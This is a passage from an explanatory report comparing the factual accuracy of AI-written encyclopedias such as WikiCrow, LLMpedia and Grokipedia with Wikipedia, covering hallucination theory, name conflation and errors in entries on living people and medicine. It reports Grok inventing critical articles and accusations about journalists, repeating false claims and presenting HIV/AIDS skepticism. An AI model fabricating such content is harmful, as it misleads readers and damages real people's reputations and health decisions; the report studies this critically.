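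The study doesn't grade errors by severity. The genes on Bayer's list include MSH2, in which inherited mutations greatly increase the risk of bowel cancer. A mistake about that risk would count as one unsupported statement, the same as a mistake about where in the cell the protein is found. With only 38 reasoning errors across both works, there would probably have been too few severe ones to compare anyway.

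### The genes without a full article

The accuracy comparison covers only genes that already had a decent Wikipedia article, 19% of the 19,255 that FutureHouse counted. For the other 15,616, WikiCrow is useful if it is better than what a researcher would otherwise use, even if it is no more accurate than Wikipedia.

FutureHouse estimated that a human expert would need about 60,000 hours to write the missing articles, or 30 years at 2,000 hours a year. Its own figure of 6.8 working years assumes the expert works day and night. WikiCrow drafted all the articles from 871,000 papers in a few days. At the average 2024 price, the set would cost about $70,000.

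This is a good argument for the readers FutureHouse had in mind. A biologist who finds an unfamiliar gene in an experiment can follow the citations and may save hours of reading, even if one statement in ten is wrong. The biologist does have alternatives, since FutureHouse mentions that researchers also use Google and UniProt, a protein database. The argument is weaker for a patient with a worrying genetic test result, who can't easily check a paper on protein structure.

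It also assumes that accuracy on well-covered genes carries over to the rest, which the 2024 study didn't test. The 2023 check of 100 statements apparently did cover the newly written articles, but it was small and unblinded, and it tested an older version that often confused genes with similar names, such as GSDMD and GSDME. By 2024 this confusion had become rare, at least for the better-covered genes, with two cases in 171 statements.

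### LLMpedia against Grokipedia

The WikiCrow study compares AI with people in one field. The largest comparison on general subjects, by Saeed and Razniewski, is between two AI-written encyclopedias, Grokipedia and LLMpedia. It covers the same 1,000 heavily edited subjects as their vocabulary comparison. The Grokipedia entries were downloaded on 24 February 2026, and GPT-5-mini wrote the LLMpedia entries from memory. An AI model checked up to ten claims from each entry against the Wikipedia article and, separately, against pages from a list of approved sites that excluded Wikipedia.

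| | LLMpedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| True rate, checked against Wikipedia | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| False claims, checked against Wikipedia | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Unverifiable, checked against Wikipedia | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| True rate, checked against other sites | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| False claims, checked against other sites | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Unverifiable, checked against other sites | 23.0% | 24.9% |

This result is surprising because a small model with no documents did better than a system that almost certainly had access to Wikipedia's text. The difference in false claims is too large to be due to chance and is about the same with either kind of evidence. It depends on the checking model, but a person who reviewed 33 of that model's "refuted" verdicts against Wikipedia agreed with 27.

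The difference in true rates is less informative. It shrinks from 6.9 points to 2.9 when the evidence comes from other sites, and 2.9 is only about twice the standard error. Much of the remaining difference is probably due to length. Grokipedia's entries averaged 7,376 words, LLMpedia's 2,016 and Wikipedia's 4,105, so a Grokipedia entry can include more details that the Wikipedia article omits, and the checker would label those unverifiable even if they were true.

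Grokipedia looks worse when errors are counted per entry instead of per claim. Its false claims were a little over twice as frequent as LLMpedia's and its entries were 3.7 times as long, so a typical Grokipedia entry might contain about eight times as many false statements. This assumes that the ten claims are typical of the entry. The longer entry would also contain more than three times as many true statements.

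All 1,000 subjects are heavily edited and well known, which suits a model writing from memory. On a random sample of LLMpedia entries whose subjects Wikipedia covers, the true rate was only 68.4%. Saeed and Razniewski have published an audit of 20,092 claims on 2,010 subjects, so anyone can read the verdicts. They have not published an equivalent score for Wikipedia, so the comparison shows which of two AI-written works is more accurate, but not whether either is as accurate as Wikipedia.

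### Wikipedia as the answer key

A test that uses Wikipedia as the answer key can't show that another work is more accurate than Wikipedia, because Wikipedia would score 100% by definition. Suppose Wikipedia makes 100 claims and three are wrong. An AI-written work that copies all 100 scores 100%, while one that corrects the three mistakes scores 97%, because the checker marks each correction as refuted. If the work adds a true fact that Wikipedia lacks, the checker marks it as unverifiable, which also lowers the share of its claims marked true.

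Such a test can still limit how different the two works are. Where they agree, they are right or wrong together, so one can only be more accurate than the other on claims where they disagree. If *w* is Wikipedia's error rate, *a* is the AI-written work's error rate and *d* is the share of claims on which they contradict each other, then

*w* − *d* ≤ *a* ≤ *w* + *d*

This applies only to claims that both the AI-written encyclopedia and Wikipedia address. Of the Grokipedia claims that Wikipedia's articles either supported or contradicted, about 2.7% were contradicted. If the verdicts were right, Grokipedia's error rate on those claims was within 2.7 percentage points of Wikipedia's. For LLMpedia the limit is 1.4 points. So on facts that Wikipedia also gives about famous subjects, Grokipedia and LLMpedia were both close to Wikipedia in accuracy, though the test doesn't show whether either was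 more or less accurate.

For Grokipedia, this closeness comes partly from copying, as *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) confirms, and a copied mistake counts as supported. But *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that Grok had concentrated its rewriting on Wikipedia's highest-quality articles, especially in biography, politics, society and history. The 1,000 heavily edited subjects probably include many of these articles, so Grokipedia's more ordinary entries may contradict Wikipedia less often.

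The limit doesn't cover the 19.1% of Grokipedia's claims that Wikipedia couldn't settle, which would include most of its new material. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia cites many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, and that it has dozens of citations to sites such as Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, and Infowars, a conspiracy-theory site. A bad source can be right about a date, so these citations don't measure accuracy, but they are a reason to expect more errors in the added text than in the copied text.

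To avoid the problem, a study can judge both works by evidence that comes from neither, as Nature did with its experts and Skarlinski and colleagues did with cited papers. Saeed and Razniewski's second check, against other sites, could do the same for general subjects. They used it to check LLMpedia and Grokipedia but not Wikipedia's own articles. Including those would have been easy and very informative.

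### The Wiki Live Challenge

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Wiki Live Challenge*, compared AI-written articles with 100 Wikipedia articles. The Wikipedia articles were created between March and December 2025 and had already earned "Good Article" status, which editors award after a review. The researchers chose them from 304 such articles for their many references and detailed structure. In December 2025 they asked 11 deep research agents, which search the web at length before writing a report, to write on the same subjects without using Wikipedia. The agents included products from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity.

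To assess the quality of writing, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each AI article with the Wikipedia one on 39 criteria and had to pick a winner on each. The two best systems won more than half of the criteria: Google's agent running on Gemini 3 Pro (58%) and an open-source framework running on GPT-5 (54%). The judge might favour the style of its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Wang and colleagues conclude that a substantial gap remains between current agents and human authors, which is true of most of the systems but not of these two.

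The factual results were worse. No system's articles contained more than 31% of the facts in the Wikipedia articles. In the entry on parasitic ants, for example, every system covered the general definitions but missed precise figures such as gene counts. Depending on the system, 7.6% to 24.7% of statements conflicted with Wikipedia, and 2.9% to 6.9% conflicted with the pages they cited. In articles by the two best writing systems, the citations fully supported about two thirds of statements.

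An article can have low coverage and still be accurate, because two good articles on the same subject can choose different facts, especially when one author can't read the other's work. Some agents read Wikipedia anyway, and Wang and colleagues removed statements that cited the original article before measuring coverage. This removed 23% of the Gemini 3 Pro agent's statements, so its coverage score of 29% is probably too low. The citation scores are also uncertain, because some cited pages were behind paywalls and some systems cite only part of what they read.

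The conflict rates are more worrying, and much higher than the 1.8% for Grokipedia. But they are again measured against Wikipedia, so they include any cases where the agent was right and Wikipedia was wrong. They also don't show that these agents write worse encyclopedias than Grok does, because the agents' subjects were newer and less famous, the agents were not supposed to read Wikipedia, and the two studies extract and match claims differently.

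Good Articles are also a hard standard, because a system could fall well short of them and still be better than the typical Wikipedia article, which is a stub or little more. Averaged over all systems, the AI articles won fewer than 20% of the writing criteria in history and mathematics but more than 40% in the natural sciences. These figures measure writing rather than accuracy, but they are a reason not to assume that WikiCrow's success with genes would carry over to history.

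### Newer models

These comparisons cover GPT-4-Turbo (WikiCrow), GPT-5-mini (LLMpedia), whichever versions of Grok had written Grokipedia by February 2026, and the research agents of December 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, and a WikiCrow built today would very likely have a lower error rate. It is hard to say how much lower, because the evidence from late 2026 mostly measures something else.

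*GauntletScore* (2026), a paper on automatic fact-checking, cites Vectara's leaderboard of 22 October 2026, where the hallucination rates of the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. The leaderboard tests how models summarize documents they are given, so these rates can't be converted into errors per encyclopedia entry. But they suggest that a current model using retrieval still writes some unsupported text.

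Adair checked Grokipedia more recently than Saeed and Razniewski did, and in November 2026 he still called it littered with mistakes. Updates had stopped between late April and September, so older models may have written much of what he read.

Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared 1,614 American politicians' biographies on Grokipedia and Wikipedia in February and November 2026. For nine in ten Republicans and about half of Democrats, the Grokipedia version reads as if a more conservative author had written it. The most liberal politicians' biographies are further left on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. These comparisons measure slant, which can change while accuracy stays much the same. When Saeed and Razniewski told models to write as a neutral, left-leaning or conservative author, the emphasis and vocabulary changed on contested subjects, but precision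 differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

### Where AI is better on average

There is good evidence that articles on well-studied human genes are better on average when written by a system that retrieves papers, if "better" means that the citations support the text. Those articles are probably also more factually accurate on average, given the reasoning errors and the multiple-choice results, but the evidence for that is thinner. For the thousands of genes without a full article, the main argument for WikiCrow is coverage.

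On famous general subjects, the evidence suggests that Grokipedia and Wikipedia are about equally accurate on the facts that both give. It is unclear whether the accuracy of Grokipedia's additional material makes the whole work better or worse. It is also unclear how the two compare on most of history, law, medicine and biography. A fair test in those fields would need experts to judge both works blind, as Nature's reviewers did, and enough entries to count serious errors separately.

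## Why errors gather in some entries

Errors in an AI-written encyclopedia gather in entries where the training text rarely mentions a fact, where several people share a name, where sources are poor or contradict one another, and where facts have changed since people wrote about them. The first problem mostly affects obscure entries, but the other three can also cause errors in entries on well-known people and medicines.

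### Facts that the training text rarely mentions

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes systematic facts from arbitrary ones. A systematic fact, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follows from a rule, so a model can get it right without having seen it. An arbitrary fact, such as somebody's birthday, can't be worked out from anything else the model has learned. Much of an encyclopedia consists of arbitrary facts.

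Kalai and Vempala proved that a model trained only to imitate text will get arbitrary facts wrong at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". The reasoning goes like this:

1. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there only once.
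2. Then about 20% of the birthday statements in new text of the same kind will concern people whose birthday never appeared in the training text. (Alan Turing devised this estimate. Many single appearances are a sign that many other people just missed appearing.)
3. A model that imitates the text well will state birthdays for such people about as often as the text does.
4. It has no information about them, so it picks one of 365 dates and is wrong 364 times out of 365.

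The facts seen once are therefore mainly a gauge of how many the model never saw. The exact result holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. With 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of them about people who appear once, the minimum error rate for a perfectly calibrated model is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. Kalai and colleagues proved that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1%, so the 18% minimum is close to the lowest achievable rate. With only a million statements, the guaranteed minimum drops below 8%.

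These rates give more weight to people who are mentioned more often. Einstein may account for thousands of the statements and a minor chemist for one, but an encyclopedia would give each a single entry. If such a model wrote an entry on everyone, the share of entries with a wrong birthday would probably be well above 20%.

The proof assumes that each right answer is random and independent of the others, that there is only one way to write each fact, that the training text contains no errors, and that questions come up in the same proportions as in that text. Errors in the text would only make the model worse. The assumption of randomness makes the result too pessimistic, since a guess that a chemist called Schmidt was born in Germany would often be right. The original 2023 version also assumes that the unseen facts are about equally likely. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this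 assumption, that version guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough.

The theorem's most important assumption is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Here, calibration roughly means that the model gives its more likely answers as often as real text does. Training on text tends to produce this, because an uncalibrated model could predict better by rescaling its probabilities. In experiments, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that the strength of the link between once-seen facts and hallucination varied a lot with the model and the data (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*). The theorem is a good guide to which facts are at risk, but not to the error rate of a particular encyclopedia.

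The result is also about base models, which have been trained only to imitate text, and Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for these. A program that answered from a database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Later training can teach a model to decline, but the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for answering "I don't know", so a model that always guessed would outscore one that declined when unsure.

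They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right answer earns one. They think it impractical to match the penalty to real-world harm, because harm depends on the user and the application. An encyclopedia publisher is better placed to do this than a benchmark designer, and could require 50% confidence for a station's opening year and 99% for a drug dose.

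An encyclopedia can also leave out an uncertain fact, such as a birthday, more gracefully than a chatbot can decline a question. LLMpedia's instructions discourage such omissions. By default, the model is asked for about 716 words on any subject, famous or not, and must use every section heading it has proposed. Saeed and Razniewski tested an optional step in which the model lists facts first and only those it is at least 75% sure of are kept. In a trial with 500 articles per setting, this cut refuted claims from 4.5% to 3.6% and unverifiable ones from 6.0% to 3.4%, so the model's confidence is some guide to its accuracy. Letting the model reason for longer raised refuted claims from 4.5% to 8.2%, apparently because it added speculative detail.

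Retrieval weakens the result further. One good document can be enough for a model to get a fact right, even if the fact was rare in training, which is why WikiCrow can write about genes that few papers discuss. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has retrieved, since software can check the draft against the text. But obscure subjects have fewer documents to find, and when the search fails, the model must again guess or decline to answer.

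This cause of error gives no reason to expect mistakes in facts that the training text repeats many times, such as the maximum dose of paracetamol, though a model may also lack the capacity to store everything in its training text. Facts that the text rarely repeats are at risk, such as the dose of a drug for a very rare disease or the details of a private person's life.

### LLMpedia's entries far from the starting subject

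LLMpedia directly tests how accuracy changes as subjects become more obscure. Saeed and Razniewski sampled entries by how many links separated them from Vannevar Bush, the starting subject, and checked them against Wikipedia.

| Links from Bush | Subjects found on Wikipedia | True rate | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
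| 3 | 168 of 200 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 111 of 200 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The top row is based on only ten subjects, but the fall from 84.6% to 56.0% is far too large to be due to chance. The rates cover only subjects with a Wikipedia article, so they leave out nearly half of the entries at six links. Saeed and Razniewski warn that some of those entries may be about things that don't exist.

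In their main paper, Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model makes no more false statements at six links than at one, and that the evidence for checking its claims runs out. But some of the claims that nobody can check could also be false. Saeed and Razniewski allow for this in a later paper, where they describe the unverifiable claims as "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination, the evidence cannot tell".

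The steady refuted rate is weak evidence that errors stay rare, because the checker doesn't count a claim as refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it. If the model invents a prize for a minor chemist, a short Wikipedia article that lists no prizes can't refute it. Among the claims that Wikipedia could settle, the average share refuted rose from 1.3% at two links to 3.5% at six. This could be chance, since there were about 100 subjects at six links, but a rise is what we would expect if obscure entries contain more errors.

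The true error rate at six links could be from 1%, if every unverifiable claim is right, to 44%, if every one is wrong. If unverifiable claims are wrong as often as settled ones, the rate is about 2.5%. If a quarter of them are wrong, it is about 12%.

Some evidence suggests that the model is mostly right. For 311 subjects with no Wikipedia article, other websites confirmed 57.6% of the claims and refuted 0.6%, and a model that invented most of its claims could hardly have done so well. In the entry on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia confirmed four of ten claims and neither confirmed nor refuted the other six. Other sites confirmed five of those six, though this is a single entry that Saeed and Razniewski picked as a demonstration. A human reviewer agreed with 31 of 33 "unverifiable" verdicts, so careless checking doesn't explain them.

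Other results suggest that some of the unverifiable claims are false. On a sample of 1,000 subjects that all three models had written about, the true rate was 88.6% for GPT-5-mini and 79.1% for Llama, mostly because Llama made more unverifiable claims. The Wikipedia articles were the same for both models, so gaps in Wikipedia can't explain the difference. Either Llama invented more, or it chose more obscure details. Unverifiable claims also fell by almost half when GPT-5-mini first discarded facts in which it had low confidence, which suggests that it had low confidence in many of those claims. However, its high-confidence facts may also be the ones Wikipedia is most likely to mention.

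The most likely explanation is that most unverifiable claims are true, but that errors are more common among them than among claims that can be settled using Wikipedia. To test this, researchers could give 200 random unverifiable claims from entries at six links to people with access to archives, specialist books and local newspapers. They would find about seven errors if the error rate is 3.5% and about 50 if it is 25%, so even a sample this small would clearly distinguish the two rates. The work would be slow, and some claims would stay unsettled.

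### Names that several people share

Conflation can begin before the model writes anything. When LLMpedia's software finds a link, it reduces the name to a key by ignoring capitals and punctuation, then looks for that key among the subjects it already has. If the key matches, the software treats the link as a repeat mention and discards it. Once the German city of Dresden is in the list, a link to Dresden in Maine gets no entry if the text just calls it "Dresden". The later comparison of opening words could tell the two places apart, but the link has already been discarded by then. A link to "Dresden, Maine" would pass this first check because its key is different.

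The writing step adds to the risk because the general prompt gives the model a name and some section headings, but not the article that the link came from. A model asked to write about "John Smith" has to guess which one is meant, and it could combine several people in one entry.

Retrieval doesn't solve this, because a search for a name can return pages about different people who share it. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) collected 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, with an average of 4.6 possible subjects each. They gave language models five retrieved passages per name and asked for a biography. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to another Dick Hanley, known for American football. The model combined them even though the titles of the retrieved pages distinguished the two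 men.

Each claim in that biography matches a real Wikipedia page, so checking the claims one at a time gives it a score of 100%. Chiang and Lee proposed grouping the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, then checking the group against the single page that fits best. This lowered the scores of two of the models by 8 to 16 points. LLMpedia's evaluation has some protection against merged entries when it uses a single Wikipedia article as evidence, but its web check combines up to three pages found by searching for the name, so it could pass such an entry.

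The models that Chiang and Lee tested are now very old, and the best current ones are much better at telling people apart. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested models on whether pairs of records from the Mongol world described the same person. Four commercial systems were almost perfect. A small model, Qwen3-8B, got 94% right from the context alone but only 88% when the names were included, and all 13 of its errors with names merged two different people. The similar names caused it to misjudge pairs that it had judged correctly from the context alone.

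Noticing an ambiguity unprompted is harder than resolving one when asked. In February 2026 Saeed and Razniewski found a Grokipedia entry that combined a politician with a basketball player, and another that blended three men called Martin Schmidt. These examples don't show how common the problem is among six million entries. Shared names also make it harder to find the right documents. *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need* (2026) found that a standard keyword search of 144,523 research paper titles ranked the right paper first 85.1% of the time when the name in its title was unique, but 59.4% when other papers shared it.

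As a simple precaution, *mimeo* (2026), a system that collects an expert's public work for use by AI agents, starts with one web search and one model call to decide whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the software asks the user to choose a person, or stops. An encyclopedia with millions of entries couldn't ask a human each time, but it could give every person a separate identifier and hold back the doubtful cases. People with a better-known namesake are probably most at risk, and a mix-up can be very serious if the namesake is a criminal.

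### Sources that are poor or disagree

A system can identify the right person, find plenty of documents and still copy a mistake. In his October 2025 essay *Grokipedia*, Larry Sanger, who helped start Wikipedia, reviewed the 5,901-word entry about himself. He traced several inaccuracies to bad sources and complained that Grok showed no judgement when sources conflicted. For example, the entry implied that he had opposed open editing, when he was the person who brought that model to Wikipedia. Some journalists had made the same mistake.

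Sanger considered most of the errors minor and gave the entry a C. Not all of them came from sources, since he says Grok made up a claim that his family was only nominally religious. This is a single entry from the site's first week, and Sanger has a stake in how it portrays him, though that matters less when he corrects plain facts than when he objects to emphasis.

Repetition helps a model learn facts that would otherwise be rare in its training text, but it also reinforces copied errors. Suppose a newspaper gets someone's birth year wrong and three websites copy it, while one university page gives the right year. A model trained to imitate text will usually give the wrong year, because it appears four times as often. A system with retrieval may do the same if it counts pages without checking where each got its information. Kalai and colleagues treat copied falsehoods as a separate cause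 of error, outside their theorem, and note that later training has reduced some of them, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers know about those falsehoods, but they are unlikely to give the same attention to a wrong birth year in a minor biography.

These errors probably gather in entries on controversial people and events, and on subjects with one or two unreliable sources. Sanger thought Grokipedia had richer detail because it could use many kinds of source, but that freedom also allows it to cite the unreliable sites that Triedman and Mantzarlis found in its citations.

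### Facts that have changed

A correct statement can become outdated before a reader sees it. A model's training text ends on some date, and the model has no information about later events unless it looks them up. It can also get earlier changes wrong. If someone ran a company for ten years and left a month before the training text ends, thousands of pages list them as its head and only a few list the successor.

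Retrieval helps if the system finds the newest page and identifies it as the newest. After that, the entry is only as current as its last update. During Grokipedia's long pause in updates in 2026, any facts that changed stayed wrong in its entries, however good the original research was. GPT-5-mini wrote LLMpedia's entries between January and March 2026 without retrieval, so they were already out of date when written.

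Facts that change are probably the cause most closely tied to high-stakes entries. An entry on a medieval battle rarely needs an update, but regulators revise drug warnings, and courts acquit people whose arrests made the news. An arrest also tends to get more coverage than an acquittal, so there is more old text than new. It is unclear how many errors arise this way. LLMpedia's checker has a label for errors of time, but the label covers any wrong date, year or era, so it doesn't separate outdated claims from claims that were never true.

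### Occasional errors on easy questions

Models also occasionally fail on easy material where none of these causes applies. *Humanity's First Exam* groups its prompts into 136 families of four, each with an original and three slight variations, such as different names or reordered clauses. The five best models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try. On a stricter measure, which requires four correct answers to each of the four versions (16 in total), the same five models averaged 86%.

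If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because mistakes gather on particular prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on every try.

These prompts were often isolated, though. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had it in just one of the four versions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused little trouble. If written entries behave in the same way, a correct entry on one blood-pressure drug is little evidence that the entry on the next is correct. A single quirk of the model would also be less likely to spoil every drug entry at once.

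That condition is doubtful, because 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, such as miscounting objects in a picture. The researchers had also chosen prompts that at least one model had already failed, and the models couldn't search. On the text-only families, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% by the strict measure. The finding most relevant to an encyclopedia is that in about 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle, overlooking a detail that the researchers had changed. A model that makes the same kind of mistake could read a leaflet with an unusually low maximum dose and write down the usual one.

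## What is known about high-stakes entries

Most of the evidence on high-stakes entries is about Grokipedia. Some of it is individual reports of errors that people noticed. The rest comes from large statistical studies of entries' sources and political leanings. The individual reports show real errors but not how common they are, and the large studies don't count errors.

### Living people

Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in "Bill Adair (journalist)", Grokipedia's entry on him. Seven were hallucinations, such as an award from Manhattan College that he never won, and the other 25 had different causes. Caulfield, in *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*, thinks this pattern is typical of AI systems that search the web. In his experience as a teacher of fact-checking, most of their errors come from mixing up the pages they find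 or trusting the wrong ones.

A second entry, titled "Bill Adair", merges him with a baseball player and coach of the same name who died in 2002. According to the entry, he spent 19 years in the minor leagues, briefly managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970, went to Arizona State University and then won a Pulitzer Prize. Adair couldn't count all the errors. Wikipedia has a separate article on each man, and Grok borrowed heavily from both, so ambiguous sources, a common cause of conflation, are a poor excuse here.

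Adair found no errors in Wikipedia's article on him. It is an eighth as long as Grokipedia's, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it. At Grokipedia's rate of 5.7 errors per 1,000 words, we would expect about four errors in 700 words, and the chance of finding none would be about 2% if errors were independent. A short article can also be limited to the best-documented facts, which are easier to get right.

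Adair still found the Grokipedia entries useful in some ways. Wikipedia's article dwells on trivial events, underplays larger ones and contains no criticism of his work. Grok was good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet, and he thinks AI could help Wikipedia's overworked editors add context and balance. He didn't grade the errors by severity, and the ones he describes are more embarrassing than harmful.

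False accusations of professional misconduct are more serious. Savage (2026), in *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations*, describes several in the entry on him. The entry got the basic facts about Savage, who reports on national security law for the *New York Times*, right and gave more detail than Wikipedia. The errors were in the politically charged parts, such as a section on controversies. In one passage, a *National Review* writer attacks Savage's coverage of an FBI lawyer who had altered an email. It describes an article by each man, but neither article exists. In the real dispute, Savage had pointed out mistakes in the other writer's work, and the entry's own footnote leads to that writer's concession of the main one.

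Savage believes that xAI instructed Grok to include conservative criticism, and that Grok made some up when it couldn't find enough. This is a reasonable guess, but xAI hasn't published its instructions. A less political explanation is that Grok made up criticism to fill a heading for controversies, much as LLMpedia's model has to fill every heading it proposes.

Grok can also repeat an accusation that people invented. DiResta reports in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that her original Grokipedia entry accused her team at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online misinformation, of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 American election. The team had not censored them. DiResta traces the claim to a critic, and says a journalist then put the critic's version of events into written testimony to Congress. Grok went further than the testimony by adding that her team was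 involved in Twitter's handling of a story about Hunter Biden's laptop. DiResta reported the errors, and Grok fixed them about two weeks later.

The most serious error reported in *Musk's AI answer to Wikipedia pushes racist conspiracy theories*, an article from the Irish news site The Journal, is a wrong name for the man charged over a 2023 knife attack in Dublin that set off a riot. The potential harm depends on whether the name belongs to a real person, which the article doesn't say.

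In *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, a review for PolitiFact, Tuquero (2025) found that Grok had copied Wikipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist and added that her father died in May 2021. The footnote cites a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie rock songs, which can't support the claim. Tuquero doesn't dispute the date, which may well be right, so the case is weaker evidence of a serious error than it first appears. Inventing a death would be serious in a biography, but a useless footnote on a true statement is mainly a nuisance to anyone who tries to check it.

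Wikipedia has had errors at least as bad. In May 2005 an anonymous user created an article claiming that people had once suspected John Seigenthaler, a retired newspaper editor, of involvement in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. Seigenthaler had worked for Robert Kennedy and been a pallbearer at his funeral. The article stayed up for more than four months, and Seigenthaler described the experience in *USA Today* that November. The hoaxer later said he had meant it as a joke on a colleague. Wikipedia then stopped unregistered users from creating articles in its English edition and soon adopted stricter rules for articles about living people.

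The accusation against Seigenthaler was more serious than any of those against Adair, Savage or DiResta, so human editing doesn't rule out the worst kind of error. But this is one case from Wikipedia's early years and can't show how often such errors happen there now. All four people also had somewhere to publish a complaint. Researchers are much less likely to hear about a false accusation against someone with no public platform.

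### Medicine

The documented medical errors are about HIV and vaccines. WIRED's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Pushes Far-Right Talking Points* describes a Grokipedia entry that falsely claimed the spread of pornography worsened the 1980s HIV epidemic. The Journal noted a few weeks after Grokipedia's launch that those lines seemed to be gone.

Another entry, "HIV/AIDS skepticism", is more dangerous. According to Gay Sonoma's *Elon Musk debuts far right anti trans clone of Wikipedia called Grokipedia* (2025), it presents a "scientific critique" of the idea that HIV causes AIDS. Wikipedia's equivalent article is titled "HIV/AIDS denialism". HIV does cause AIDS, and a patient who doubts this may refuse lifesaving drugs.

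DiResta objects to the entry on vaccines and autism for a similar reason. The entry gives so much space to discredited researchers, some with retracted papers, that readers may not learn that vaccines don't cause autism. Checking each claim separately could easily miss this. "This researcher published a paper linking vaccines to autism" is true, and many such statements together would get a high true rate while leaving the reader with a false belief. To catch the problem, a checker would have to ask what a parent would conclude from the whole entry.

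These cases come from the first weeks of one website. No published study seems to have had doctors or pharmacists grade a sample of AI-written encyclopedia entries on diseases or drugs. The WikiCrow test comes closest, because its articles cover the clinical significance of genes, but it didn't separate dangerous errors from harmless ones.

HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) summarises a study by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues. In February 2025, they asked five chatbots, including Grok, ten questions on each of five topics (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance). Two experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic, and 19.6% as highly problematic.

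These figures can't be read as error rates for medical entries. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, many of the questions were adversarial, meaning that the researchers worded them to draw out bad advice, whereas an encyclopedia entry on a vaccine starts from a plain title. The models are also nearly two years old, and the study had no human-written answers for comparison. Another limitation identified in the study is that the scientific material available to chatbots consists mostly of papers that are free to read, which are only 30% to 50% of those published. A system like Grokipedia, which draws on the public web, probably has much the same gap.

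The human baseline for medicine is better, though old. *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (2014) compared German Wikipedia's articles on 100 drugs taught to medical students with standard pharmacology textbooks. The articles were 99.7% accurate, and the English edition had similar results. Completeness was lower, at 83.8% overall, ranging from 91.3% for what a drug treats to 68.0% for pharmacokinetics, which is how the body absorbs, breaks down and gets rid of a drug.

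If those figures still hold, an AI-written work can be only slightly more accurate than Wikipedia on common drugs. It could be more complete, which matters a great deal if the omission is a dangerous side effect. However, the 100 drugs are all well known, and articles on rarely prescribed ones may be worse.

Some of the gaps are deliberate. *Wikipedia: A Key Tool for Global Public Health Promotion* discusses an earlier test in which a professional drug reference answered 82.5% of a set of questions and Wikipedia only 40%. Wikipedia had few factual errors but often left out doses, interactions and contraindications (reasons why a patient shouldn't take a drug). The test did not account for Wikipedia's style guide, which discourages editors from giving doses. Doses are rarely within the scope of a general encyclopedia, and a vandal or a careless editor could change a figure and seriously hurt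 someone.

The rule against giving doses is an easy way to reduce the worst harm. A wrong dose could be fatal, and readers usually lose little by the omission because they can get the dose from a pharmacist or the leaflet in the box. The rule doesn't help with interactions and contraindications, where leaving information out may itself be dangerous. It is unclear whether Grok has a similar rule. Musk described its task as adding "a lot more context" to Wikipedia's articles, and a model with that instruction could easily add the doses that Wikipedia's editors had left out on purpose.

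### Contested politics and history

There is much more data on contested subjects, though almost none of it is about factual errors. Triedman and Mantzarlis, at Cornell Tech, downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia within three days of its launch and compared the sources it cites with Wikipedia's. They used Wikipedia editors' ratings of 880 websites that often come up in the editors' disputes. The controversial articles in the table are 2,056 articles that Wikipedia classifies as controversial.

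| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Controversial articles citing a "generally unreliable" site | 53% | 85.5% |
| Controversial articles citing a blacklisted site | 2.0% | 21.7% |

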